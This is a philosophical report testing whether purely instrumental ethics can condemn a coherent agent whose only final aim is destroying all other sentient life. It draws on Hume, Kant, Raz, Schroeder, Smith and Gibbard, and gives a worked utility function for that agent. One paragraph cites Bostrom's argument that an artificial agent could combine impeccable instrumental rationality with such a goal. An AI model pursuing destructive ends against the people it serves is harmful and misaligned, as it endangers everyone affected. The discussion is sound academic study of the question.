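# Instrumental rationality as an ethical framework and the problem of agents with destructive ultimate goals

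## The question, the test case and what "condemn" can mean

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. Nearly all philosophers count it as part of practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do rather than what to believe. Some hold that it is the whole of practical reason. On that view, reasoning can show people how to get what they want but not that they want the wrong things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* frames the dispute as whether the norms of practical reasoning help us to criticise our ends or are "exclusively instrumental".

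Someone who answers "exclusively instrumental" can still have an ethics. On this view, which this report calls instrumentalist ethics, an agent can go wrong only by failing to take the means to its ends or by handling evidence badly. This covers more ordinary vice than one might expect, because drunks, liars and bullies often wreck things they care about. The hard case is an agent that reasons well and cares about nothing its conduct would wreck. This report's example is the destroyer, an agent whose one ultimate aim is to destroy all other sentient life (every other creature capable of experience). Can instrumentalist ethics condemn the destroyer, and if so, what would the condemnation mean?

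### Means, beliefs and final ends

The philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), gives a simple example of instrumental rationality: someone who wants hot coffee should warm the jug. A case from John Broome, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), shows more clearly what it is to fail at it. A hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that the only escape is through an open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He has made no mistake about the facts, and his wish to live isn't odd, but he doesn't do what he knows his own aim requires.

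A person is epistemically rational insofar as she forms and revises her beliefs to fit the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) gives the example of a husband who believes, against all the evidence, that his wife is faithful because he wants it to be true. His desire explains his belief but is not evidence for it.

An agent can meet both standards and still be mistaken. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), imagines someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief. If the bottle was labelled as gin and he had no reason to be suspicious, he hasn't handled the evidence badly either.

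A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a woman might visit a sick friend to build a reputation for kindness, in which case the visit is a means. But if she simply wants her friend to be well, her friend's good is one of her final ends. Most people have many final ends that conflict with one another, while the destroyer has only one.

### Hume's finger and Kant's poisoner

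David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) is the classic text for the view that final ends cannot be rationally criticized. Hume wrote that a man does not go against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He said the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, and of preferring what one admits to be one's own lesser good. So he was not recommending selfishness. If his argument works, neither extreme altruism nor a preference for destroying the world is contrary to reason.

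Hume argues that reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. A belief that this road leads to Memphis, for example, represents the road and may misrepresent it. But a passion, Hume's word for a desire or emotion, represents nothing. It is an "original existence", a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion therefore can't disagree with the facts, so it can't be contrary to reason.

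Hume allowed a loose sense in which people call a passion unreasonable. The passion may rest on a false belief about what exists, or it may lead someone to choose useless means because he has misjudged causes and effects. In both cases, strictly speaking, the judgment is at fault, not the passion. The desire usually goes away once the judgment is corrected. For example, someone may long for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious, and stop longing for it once he is convinced that it isn't.

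The character in Hume's example cares more about a finger than about the world, whereas the destroyer wants the world's creatures gone. This difference doesn't affect the argument, which applies to any desire, whatever its object.

It is doubtful, though, that Hume was an instrumentalist. The man on the windowsill has no false belief, so by Hume's reasoning he commits no offence against reason, although he seems a clear case of practical irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers now read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, who thought that actions and intentions are no more open to rational criticism than desires are. Instrumentalists can take from Hume the idea that final ends are immune to rational criticism, but they need other support for their claim that agents are at fault when they neglect the means to their ends.

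Immanuel Kant, who took that commitment to be the easy part, distinguishes two kinds of command in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for getting something else that one wills, as in "If you intend to go to law school, take the admissions test." If you give up on law school, the command no longer applies. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself. "Help the person drowning next to you" is supposed to be categorical, so it still applies if you don't care whether they drown. More broadly, a categorical requirement is any requirement that binds an agent whatever its ends are.

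Hypothetical imperatives prescribe the means to an end, whether or not the end is good. Kant remarks that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are of equal value in that each serves its purpose perfectly. The destroyer can therefore use such instructions as well as anyone.

Kant warned that a command may look categorical but actually be hypothetical. "Do not make lying promises" might mean that such promises are wrong in themselves, or only that people who get caught making them lose others' trust. On the second reading, the command gives no reason to someone who doesn't mind losing that trust. An argument that the destroyer should hold back for fear of retaliation is also hypothetical, because it works only if retaliation would deprive the destroyer of something it wants.

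Kant's own discussion offers a motive for keeping the hypothetical imperatives and dropping the categorical ones. He says that how hypothetical imperatives can bind us needs no special explanation, because whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs his conduct. He thinks only the moral, or categorical, imperative needs such an explanation, and he believed he could provide one. A reader who finds his explanation unconvincing can still accept the hypothetical imperatives.

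### Desires or values

"What would it be rational for her to do?" can mean "Which action would cohere with the rest of her aims and beliefs?" It can also mean "What does she have reason to do?", which is the question she asks when she deliberates. These two questions can have different answers, and how much the answers differ depends on where reasons come from.

On a desire-based theory, what an agent has reason to do depends on what it desires. In the subjective version, the agent ought to do what would best satisfy its strongest intrinsic desires (desires for things wanted for their own sake) if its circumstances were as it believes them to be. In the objective version, it ought to do what would best satisfy those desires in its actual circumstances. If a man wants gin and mistakes a glass of petrol for it, he ought to drink it according to the subjective version but not the objective one.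 On a value-based theory, what an agent has reason to do depends on what is worth doing, whatever the agent desires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a madman to distinguish the theories. His strongest intrinsic desire is to start a nuclear war, and he knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for starting one. If he forms the intention, his attitudes fit together. Because he is right about the button, both the subjective and objective versions imply that he ought to intend to press it. On a value-based theory he presumably ought not to, because a nuclear war is not worth bringing about.

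The value-based theorist can reach the welcome verdict against the madman without finding any error in his reasoning. But she must then explain what makes some things worth doing regardless of anyone's desires, and how that fact bears on a man who is unmoved by it.

Much of the appeal of instrumentalist ethics is that it assumes little. It relies on facts about what agents want, what they believe, what the evidence supports and what causes what. Some philosophers, including J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce, have concluded that ordinary moral claims are systematically false because they presuppose reasons that hold regardless of desire, and no such reasons exist. An instrumentalist can agree that there are none and still give advice.

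An instrumentalist critic can also answer an agent who asks "what is that to me?", because the criticism starts from what the agent already cares about. Defenders of instrumental rationality have a quicker argument than anyone has for charity or justice. Peter Railton argues that someone who asks why he should bother with practical rationality is in effect asking whether it would advance his ends, and so has already shown some commitment to it. James Dreier makes the related point that nobody can give a reason for anything to a person who refuses to draw any inference from ends to means.

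Instrumentalism also does not imply that people are or should be selfish. Williams insists that an agent's motivations include loyalties, commitments and concern for others, and that all of these can give the agent reasons to act. For an agent with ordinary human attachments, the resulting ethics may look quite decent.

Instrumentalism faces serious objections. Dreier's argument seems to fall short of a desire-based theory, because even if an agent must be disposed to take means in order to respond to reasons at all, nothing follows about what it has reason to do. Jean Hampton and others have argued that the "ought" in "you ought to take the means" is no less mysterious than the moral "ought". Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), argues that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, because there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends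 unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends. These objections don't by themselves show that the destroyer is at fault. If Hampton is right that both "oughts" are mysterious, it may be that neither binds anyone.

### The destroyer and the benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers have met a would-be destroyer of the world before, but with a different motive. In 1958 R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied to Karl Popper's proposal that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart asked readers to suppose that a ruler controls a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Some suffering is certain to occur before everyone now alive has died naturally. Using the weapon would therefore diminish suffering, and if that is the only thing that matters, using it is the ruler's duty. Smart thought the act plainly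 wicked and took this to count against the theory. He called the ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". (The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar argument three years earlier, according to Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*.)

The world-exploder's final end is less suffering. Killing everyone is only a means, and people can be argued with about means. Knutsson collects considerations one might raise. If only humans died, there would be room for more suffering wild animals and no humans left to help them. If every sentient creature on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. If humans survived, they might someday reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. On the other hand, killing them would prevent them from spreading suffering by colonising space. The world-exploder should listen to these reasons, and a good enough case could persuade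 the ruler to leave the weapon alone without any change in what the ruler ultimately wants.

The same arguments do not dissuade the destroyer. It does not care that its victims might have gone on to relieve a great deal of suffering, and the possibility that sentient life could evolve again gives it a reason to make the destruction more thorough.

The destroyer in the test case has only one ultimate goal, the destruction of all other sentient life. The case excludes a destroyer that kills for revenge or glory, out of pity, or because it thinks its victims are demons, since each of those motives contains either a further end or a belief that could be corrected. The destroyer doesn't value its own survival as an end, though survival may be useful to it as a means. Whether survival must be useful to it is a separate question. Its preferences can be consistent, since an agent can rank outcomes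 by how much destruction they contain as consistently as by anything else.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was, which would make the destroyer possible. He is writing about artificial agents, and by intelligence he means something close to instrumental rationality. His argument doesn't require Hume to be right. Even if there are objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, he says, an agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still have impeccable instrumental rationality. That is enough for the question here, though it leaves open whether a destroyer that did fully understand those facts would keep its aim.

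### Four things a critic might mean

People who agree that the destroyer is appalling may be accusing it of quite different things. One is irrationality. Foot describes irrational actions as those in which a man in some way defeats his own purposes, and instrumentalists would also count believing against the evidence as irrational. This would be the most damaging accusation, because the destroyer could not dismiss it as a matter of taste, so philosophers may be tempted to make it even when it is unjustified. Williams thinks that once a critic has conceded that nothing in an agent's motives would lead it to change course, calling it irrational is "bluff".

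A critic might instead claim that the destroyer has a reason to stop, whether or not it has reasoned badly. The gin drinker, for example, has a reason to put down the glass, though he is not irrational to drink from it. Conversely, someone may be irrational for failing to do something he has no reason to do. A poisoner who wants his victim dead but can't be bothered to buy the poison is irrational in the same way as the hotel guest. Yet unless one holds a desire-based theory of reasons, it seems bizarre to infer that he has a reason to buy it.

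Or the critic might mean that the destroyer is bad, or acts wrongly, by a standard it need not share. Standards often apply to people who reject them. In Foot's example, a club secretary tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary doesn't take it back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation in the club. The rule still applies to him, but that doesn't settle whether he has any reason to comply. Foot argued in 1972 that moral rules work the same way, and that we can convict the man who sees no reason to obey them "of villainy but not of inconsistency". Voorhoeve notes that she took different positions on the question earlier and later in her career.

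It is tempting to run this moral verdict together with the claim about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons for action shows the trouble that follows, using Hitler's order of genocide. Here are three claims, each with something going for it:

- Some actions are wrong for any agent, whatever it desires.
- An action is wrong for an agent only if the agent has a reason not to do it.
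- An agent has a reason not to do something only if holding back would serve some desire it has.

These claims can't all be true. Relativists and sceptics about morality give up the claim that some actions are wrong whatever one desires. Foot, in 1972, gave up the link between wrongness and reasons, so she could say that Hitler acted wrongly even if he had no reason to refrain. Value-based theorists deny that reasons depend on desire. A real dictator wants many things, and restraint would probably serve some of them, so one can hope to avoid choosing which claim to reject. The destroyer wants only destruction, so the choice can't be avoided unless restraint would somehow serve that goal.

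Finally, a critic may mean that everyone else has reason to resist the destroyer. This need not involve a moral verdict or any claim about the destroyer's own reasons. Villagers have excellent reason to stop a man-eating tiger, even though they don't think it has done wrong. Williams says that we have reason to encourage unselfish dispositions in other people because we have them ourselves, which locates the reason in us and not in the person we are trying to influence. Similarly, a desire-based theorist can say that anyone who wants to go on living, or wants somebody else to, has reason to stop the destroyer. But on the same theory, the destroyer has reason to fight back if it can succeed only by overcoming its opponents.

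## What instrumental rationality can fault in a destructive agent

An agent with terrible ends can still be faulted instrumentally if it pursues them incoherently. The clearest case is an agent that intends an end but doesn't intend the means it believes necessary. Suppose the destroyer intends to kill everyone on an island and believes it will do so only if it sets out to build a weapon, but never intends to build one. It is then in the same position as the hotel guest on the windowsill.

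The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy narrows this fault with three conditions, which many apparent offenders don't meet. First, the agent must believe the means are necessary. Someone who plans to go to Alaska but refuses to fly may be planning to go by sea. Second, the agent must believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who expects an extraction to hurt must intend to use her instruments, but she needn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. Third, the agent must believe it has to form the intention now. A first-year student who intends to earn a doctorate can wait until she has finished her dissertation before she intends to file the final paperwork. Likewise, a destructive agent whose plan takes decades can leave most of the plan for later without being incoherent.

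Intentions can also conflict with each other. A destroyer with one missile might intend to fire it at one city and also intend to fire it at another, knowing that it can't do both. An agent can also be irrational by refusing to intend what it believes it ought to. This would apply to a destroyer that believed it ought to spare everyone and carried on regardless, but the test case doesn't say that the destroyer believes this.

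Instrumental rationality can fault a destructive agent for having circular preferences. Suppose the agent prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with A, it should be willing to give up a little each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. If each swap requires letting one victim go, the agent ends up with its original plan and three fewer victims.

In all these cases, some of the agent's attitudes don't fit with others, and the agent can fix this by changing whichever one it likes. The destroyer can become coherent by starting to build the weapon, settling on one city and giving up one of its three preferences, all while still wanting everyone dead.

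### A utility function for the destroyer

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a more exact test. It gives each outcome a number, called its utility, to represent how highly an agent ranks it. In this theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Textbooks usually credit John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), with four axioms that a consistent ranking of lotteries must satisfy. An agent satisfies all four if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

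Suppose the destroyer's utility is minus the number of other sentient beings alive on some fixed future date. In a world with only ten others, its utility is 0 if none of them is alive on that date, −4 if four are, and −10 if all ten are. Between two lotteries, it prefers the one with the lower expected number of survivors.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The destroyer meets this requirement because every lottery here has an expected number of survivors, and it prefers the lottery with the lower number or is indifferent if the numbers are equal.

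Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. If A leaves no more expected survivors than B, and B no more than C, then A leaves no more than C. This destroyer therefore can't have the circular preferences that left the other destroyer with three fewer victims.

Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, in its eyes, as getting B for certain. Let A be no survivors, B four survivors and C ten survivors. A gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C has an expected utility of

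0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4,

which is the utility of B. So the destroyer is indifferent between leaving four creatures alive for certain and taking a 60% chance of killing all ten and a 40% chance of killing none. If the chance of killing all ten is any higher, it prefers the gamble.

Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them. Let G be a gamble with a 70% chance of no survivors and a 30% chance of ten. Its expected utility is −3, so the destroyer prefers it to B, which is worth −4. Now suppose the destroyer gets the option it chose only if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, eight creatures survive whichever option it chose.

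- If it chose G, the whole package is worth ½ × (−3) + ½ × (−8) = −5.5.
- If it chose B, the whole package is worth ½ × (−4) + ½ × (−8) = −6.

The agent still prefers G, because the coin halves the gap between the options, from 1 to ½, without changing which is better. Any other probability above zero would also leave the ranking unchanged.

This result was predictable, because any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of some finite number attached to each outcome satisfies the axioms, whatever the number measures. Deleting the minus sign gives an agent that wants as many others as possible to live. That agent also satisfies the axioms, even though whenever either agent prefers one lottery to another, the other agent has the opposite preference.

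A destroyer does violate the continuity axiom if total destruction matters infinitely more to it than anything short of that. Such a destroyer would take any chance of killing all ten, however small, over the certainty of killing nine. Continuity requires that some gamble between killing all ten and killing none be exactly as good to it as killing nine, but no gamble is. It prefers the gamble if there is any chance of killing all ten, and prefers to kill nine if there is none. A rescuer who would take any chance of saving all ten over the certainty of saving nine violates continuity in the same way, so the violation doesn't depend on the goal being destructive. Philosophers also dispute whether instrumental rationality requires all four axioms, and if it doesn't, the destroyer has fewer to satisfy.

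### Nozick's further conditions

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick called instrumental rationality "the default theory", meaning that everyone who discusses rationality can take it for granted, but he asked whether it is the whole of rationality. He proposed twenty-three conditions on rational preferences. Pacuit's lecture slides, *Rationality* (2010), present two that seem as though they might fault an agent with destructive ultimate goals.

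A person lacks what Nozick calls "rational integration" if she desires something and also desires not to desire it. A destroyer that loathed its own aim would lack it. But the destroyer in the test case has destruction as its only final end, so it could want to lose its desire to destroy only if losing it would lead to more destruction, which it normally wouldn't.

The other condition concerns preferring one thing to another for no reason. According to Nozick, a person who prefers x to y should either be willing to switch her preference for a small gain, have some reason to prefer x to y, or have some reason to prefer *having* that preference. The destroyer may be unable to give any reason for preferring a lifeless world, since it doesn't derive that preference from any other. But it can probably still satisfy the condition. An agent with a settled preference for destruction will destroy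 more than one that keeps changing its mind, so by its own standards it has a reason to want to keep the preference.

That reason looks circular, and Nozick could refuse to count it. But he would then be requiring final preferences to rest on reasons that don't come from what the agent wants, and an instrumentalist denies that such reasons exist. Many harmless people would also fail this stricter requirement, including someone who simply prefers walking by rivers to walking in woods and wouldn't change that preference for a small gain.

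Nozick also thought it irrational to prefer being dead for no reason, because one has to be alive to choose rationally. That condition covers only the chooser's own life, and the destroyer need not prefer its own death. Nozick's additions therefore count against a destroyer whose own preferences conflict, but they don't change the result for the destroyer in the test case.

### The poisoner's reason

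The instrumental standard fails to condemn a destructive agent and, worse, may imply that the agent has a reason to kill. If agents ought to take the means to their ends, then a man who makes it his goal to kill someone seems to acquire a reason to buy poison just by adopting that goal. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that having an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. He writes that a man's end of killing an innocent person is "no reason at all to buy poison", not even a reason that other reasons outweigh. Yet he agrees that a would-be poisoner who never gets round to buying the poison is irrational. The difficulty is to explain why the poisoner is irrational if his end gave him no reason to buy it.

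Much depends on how one reads the requirement to take the means. On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you are required to intend the means. On the wide-scope reading, which John Broome and R. Jay Wallace defend, you are required either to give up the end, or to give up the belief about the means, or to intend the means. If E stands for intending the end, B for the belief about the means, M for intending the means and O for "you are required to make it true that", the two readings are:

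- Narrow: if (E and B), then O(M)
- Wide: O(if E and B, then M)

The destroyer intends to kill everyone and believes that to do so it must set out to build a weapon. On the narrow reading, it is therefore required to intend to build one. The wide reading doesn't imply this, because it governs the combination of attitudes rather than any one of them.

So the destroyer can satisfy the wide reading of the requirement either by giving up its destructive aim or by going ahead with the weapon. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman intends to kill her boss, knows she ought to give up the intention, and instead makes herself coherent by deciding to poison the office coffee. She goes against her own judgment about what she ought to do, yet she still seems to satisfy *some* requirement when she settles on the means. The destroyer is in a better position than she is, because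 it doesn't judge that it ought to stop. An aid worker who can't face the journey to a famine can likewise satisfy the requirement by giving up the aim of feeding the hungry.

On a desire-based theory, the wide reading may not block the poisoner's reason to buy poison. It keeps his *intention* from creating a reason, but on this theory the reason comes from his desire to see the man dead, which he had before he formed any intention.

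### Whether there is an instrumental norm at all

Raz thinks the wide reading fails to block the poisoner's reason even when desires are left out of it. His argument depends on the difference between what one ought to do and what one has a reason to do, which Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* (2005) illustrates with milk. Suppose you ought to buy a gallon of milk and the shop sells two brands. It doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A. But if you have a *reason* to buy milk, you do seem to have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, although no reason to buy both. Now suppose the destroyer has a reason to either drop its aim or build its weapon. By the same logic, it has a reason to drop its aim, which is welcome, but also a reason to build its weapon, which the wide reading was meant to avoid.

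Raz's own solution is to deny that ends give people reasons at all. People have reason to take the means to things that are worth achieving, whether or not they care about those things. He imagines a woman named Annabel who cares only about her career and not at all about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child, and so a reason to buy food. By this principle, the destroyer has reason to help keep its intended victims alive and no reason to build a weapon to kill them.

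According to Raz, a poisoner who never buys his poison has malfunctioning capacities for deciding and acting. This is a defect in him even though he hasn't failed to do anything he had reason to do. The same capacities are involved in adopting ends. Someone who believes he should care how well he teaches, but doesn't, shows weakness of will about an end. Someone who does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on his students' essays, but doesn't write them, shows weakness of will about a means. Raz thinks that both fall short of the same standard. The "myth" in his title is that there is a separate norm of instrumental rationality.

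If Raz is right, instrumentalist ethics loses its foundation, because it took the instrumental norm to be the secure part of practical reason. But Raz assumes that some reasons are not instrumental, and he doesn't try to persuade anyone who doubts it. His view could also be used to make another objection to the destroyer, which relies on the same assumption. He holds that having an end normally involves believing that it is worth having. The destroyer would then falsely believe that a lifeless world is worth bringing about. But that belief is false only if what is worth having doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

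Schroeder replies that Raz's account also gives the poisoner a reason. Raz describes proper functioning as an ideal, so presumably there is some reason to function properly. For a man who intends to poison someone, buying the poison is one way of functioning properly, so by the same reasoning as in the milk example, he has a reason to buy it.

Schroeder suggests that perhaps we should accept this, since very weak reasons tend to sound like no reasons. "You have a reason to eat your car" sounds plainly false. It sounds slightly less crazy once you hear the reason (the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron), and less crazy again when the speaker adds that it is about as weak as reasons get. An aspiring axe-murderer may similarly have a reason to sharpen his axe, but one so weak that the claim sounds false. Schroeder also argues that the wide reading misses a difference between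 satisfying a requirement and escaping it. If the person you made a promise to releases you from it, you haven't broken your promise, but you haven't kept it either. Giving up an end seems similar to being released, whereas taking the means seems more like keeping the promise.

The car example is less reassuring in the destroyer's case. You have excellent reasons not to eat your car, and a desire-based theorist can trace them to things you care about, such as your teeth. But the destroyer cares about nothing that could give it a reason not to build its weapon. If a reason's weight depends on how strongly the agent wants the action's result, the destroyer's reason to build the weapon is as weighty as any it has.

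Schroeder believes that all reasons derive from desires, so he needs the reasons to take the means to an immoral end to carry little weight, and he suggests how the end's immorality might weaken them. If you see Tom leave a library with a stolen book, you have evidence that Tom is a thief. If you learn that Tom has an identical twin, the evidence gets weaker, and a third identical brother would weaken it further. The immorality of an end might weaken the reason to take the means in the same way, until the reason has almost no weight. This could well work, but an instrumentalist who uses it must first show that the destroyer's end is immoral.

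In *Against All Reason*, Finlay doubts that there is any instrumental norm. He argues that a genuine norm of reason must be possible to break, and that it must be reasonable to expect any reasoner to comply with it. He revises the instrumental norm to meet the second condition, so that it requires, roughly, that if you intend an end and believe a certain means is necessary, you either intend the means or stop intending the end. But he argues that nobody can break this revised norm, because intending an end just is intending to do whatever you believe it requires.

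Finlay's example is a smoker who resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and later lights a cigarette. Finlay cannot imagine him doing so while still intending never to smoke again. The smoker has either given up his resolution or switched to a new one ("this will be the last, I swear"), or he is deceiving himself. If Finlay is right, the hotel guest on the windowsill no longer intends to live, and the destroyer that won't take a step it thinks necessary no longer intends to destroy. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* compares a norm that nobody can break to the commands of the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who orders only what was going to happen anyway. It reports that some philosophers have seen the whole Humean version of instrumentalism this way.

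Raz objects that ends are often complicated, involving many attitudes over a long time, and that someone who neglects an end but feels conflicted and guilty about it may still have it. Finlay answers that people also feel guilty about ends they merely wish they had pursued. Intentions that have slipped someone's mind are harder for him to explain. A person can surely still intend to do something while not thinking about it, and can fail to take a necessary step as a result. Finlay suggests that this may be a failure of memory, or that she doesn't really intend the thing at that moment. The second suggestion seems especially strained.

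On Finlay's view, "ought" is always relative to some end. The destroyer ought to build its weapon if the end is killing everyone, and ought not to if the end is keeping its victims alive. Both statements are true, and there is no "ought" independent of all ends by which to choose between them. Finlay suggests that people ordinarily call someone irrational when he acts on a fleeting passion against his stable concerns, like a football player who commits a foul in a rage and loses his team the game. By that measure, a destroyer would be irrational if it spared a village in a sudden rush of pity, but not if it calmly carried out its plan.

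### The incompetent destroyer

Two agents may be equally determined to kill other creatures but differ in competence. One gathers its evidence carefully, builds a weapon and chooses the best moment to use it. The other picks its targets by divination and keeps missing its chances because it can't settle on a plan. By instrumental and epistemic standards, we can find much to fault in the second agent and nothing in the first, even though the second will probably kill fewer creatures.

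Raz accepts that an agent's confused reasoning can lead to better results and still be a fault in the agent, who deserves no credit for the luck. This is a reasonable view of rationality, and Raz can hold it comfortably because he has other standards by which the competent destroyer is worse. Instrumentalist ethics has only the standard of instrumental rationality. An instrumentalist can point out that the bungling destroyer would be free of fault if it gave up its aim, but it would be equally free of fault if it kept the aim and learned to make decisions well.

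Piper (1986), in *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification*, argues that conduct can't be morally justified by showing that it serves almost any end, even if this gives bad agents a reason to adopt it. Her example is courtesy. Being polite to everyone takes little effort, and you can't know in advance who will be in a position to help or hinder you, so courtesy is useful to people with all sorts of ends. But those people include someone who is polite in order to collect political favours and then use them to ruin his enemies. The wider the range of ends that courtesy serves, the more immoral ends it serves too. The argument does give people a reason to be courteous, but not a moral one. The destroyer could accept it and be polite while preparing its weapon.

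Piper says that one has to restrict which ends count from the start to get a moral justification. She thinks that all philosophers who use this strategy do so in some way. Hobbes, for example, assumes that each agent lives among others about as strong, intelligent and self-interested as itself. But in her example, giving your money away is a fine means to ending a famine, so anyone who wants to end the famine has a reason to do it, while it makes no sense to someone who doesn't care. She calls it a "shrinking means" because the fewer ends an action serves, the fewer people the argument applies to. If its defenders reply that they are addressing only people who share their beneficent ends, then the goodness of those ends justifies the giving, rather than instrumental rationality.

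That last step seems too strong. If giving money did nothing for the hungry, their need wouldn't justify giving it, so facts about what works must be part of the justification. Piper partly concedes this when she discusses someone who puts on a second pair of woolly socks to get to work and improve relations among his colleagues. She says one *can* call his putting on the socks virtuous insofar as it promotes his good end, which means the socks have to help even though the virtue comes from the end. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that the moral part of the justification comes from the ends.

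Piper also assumes that a moral judgment must apply to people whatever their ends are. She cites Foot as an opponent, but Foot doesn't help the instrumentalist, because Foot too judges villains by a standard other than their own success. Piper's point is that criticizing someone's poor means is only "a judgment of practical irrationality", and the competent destroyer can't be criticized for poor means. An instrumentalist could build a theory that condemns the destroyer by counting only beneficent ends, but the decision to exclude destructive ends would then be what condemned the destroyer.

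## Whether knowledge and reflection would remove the destructive aim

Instrumentalist ethics also requires agents to handle evidence well, and people often come to want different things as they learn more. The destroyer's aim doesn't rest on a false belief, but it might know its victims only as figures, the way most people know about a distant earthquake. Perhaps it would stop wanting to destroy them if it fully grasped what it was doing.

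### Brandt's test and Smith's convergence

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned this hope into a test for desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at times when they bear on what she wants. Nobody may preach to her, reward her or use loaded moral language. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

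Brandt's test would probably remove many desires. A man who grew up poor may crave far more money than he can use, and the craving might fade if he kept picturing what more money would do for him. Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning, in which an association weakens when experience keeps failing to support it. Which desires survive therefore depends on how a particular mind learns. If the destroyer's aim grew out of a childhood terror of animals, picturing harmless animals might weaken it. But if the aim didn't come from any such association, picturing its victims might leave it as strong as ever, and it would then count as rational under Brandt's test. The test can also remove desires we'd rather people kept. A student nurse who pictured infected wounds vividly and often enough might lose her wish to help the sick.

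Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. By his more demanding standard, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and tries to make its desires more unified, much as a scientist looks for a theory that explains scattered observations. For example, someone who minds her own child's pain and her neighbour's child's pain may come to mind children's pain in general. Smith claims that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Otherwise, he thinks, what you'd want after reflection would depend on the desires you happened to start with, which would make it too arbitrary to give you a reason.

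If Smith is right, the destroyer's fully rational counterpart would want it to stop. Smith finds some encouragement in the moral disagreements that argument has settled, such as the one over slavery. But the people who argued about slavery already had much in common, so their agreement is weak evidence about an agent that shares none of their concerns. Unifying the destroyer's desires won't change its aim either, because it has only one final end.

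Smith also discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich no matter how much it harms other people. Smith calls him arrogant for clinging to an opinion about reasons that nearly everyone else rejects. The destroyer needn't hold any opinion about reasons. On Smith's view, it would be incoherent for the destroyer to keep wanting to kill while believing that its fully rational self would want the killing to stop. But it would need evidence for that belief, and the main evidence would be the convergence Smith is trying to establish.

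### A Caligula without mistakes

The best-known counterexample to convergence is in Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a response to Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from the demands of consistent agency. Gibbard imagines a version of the emperor Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering and is thoroughly coherent. Other philosophers call him the ideally coherent Caligula, meaning that he has no false beliefs, conflicting aims or errors of reasoning. If he is possible, two agents can reason perfectly and still want opposite things.

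Describing someone who knows all the facts and still wants suffering doesn't prove that he could exist. But he could rank outcomes by how much suffering they contain as consistently as the destroyer ranks them by number of survivors. Anyone who thinks such a person is impossible therefore has to find a fact that he couldn't know without giving up his aim.

Sharon Street accepts that such agents are possible and that they make no mistake. On her theory, metaethical constructivism, things are valuable because creatures value them, and a value judgment is correct for an agent if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) explains the theory with Street's example of two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its own death. The first has a reason not to eat a poisonous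 plant and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous. Either can be wrong about the plant, but the second isn't wrong to value its own death.

On Street's theory, an agent with many values can be mistaken about a value as well as about means, because one of its values may fail when tested against the others. The destroyer has no other final value to test its aim against, so it can only be wrong about means.

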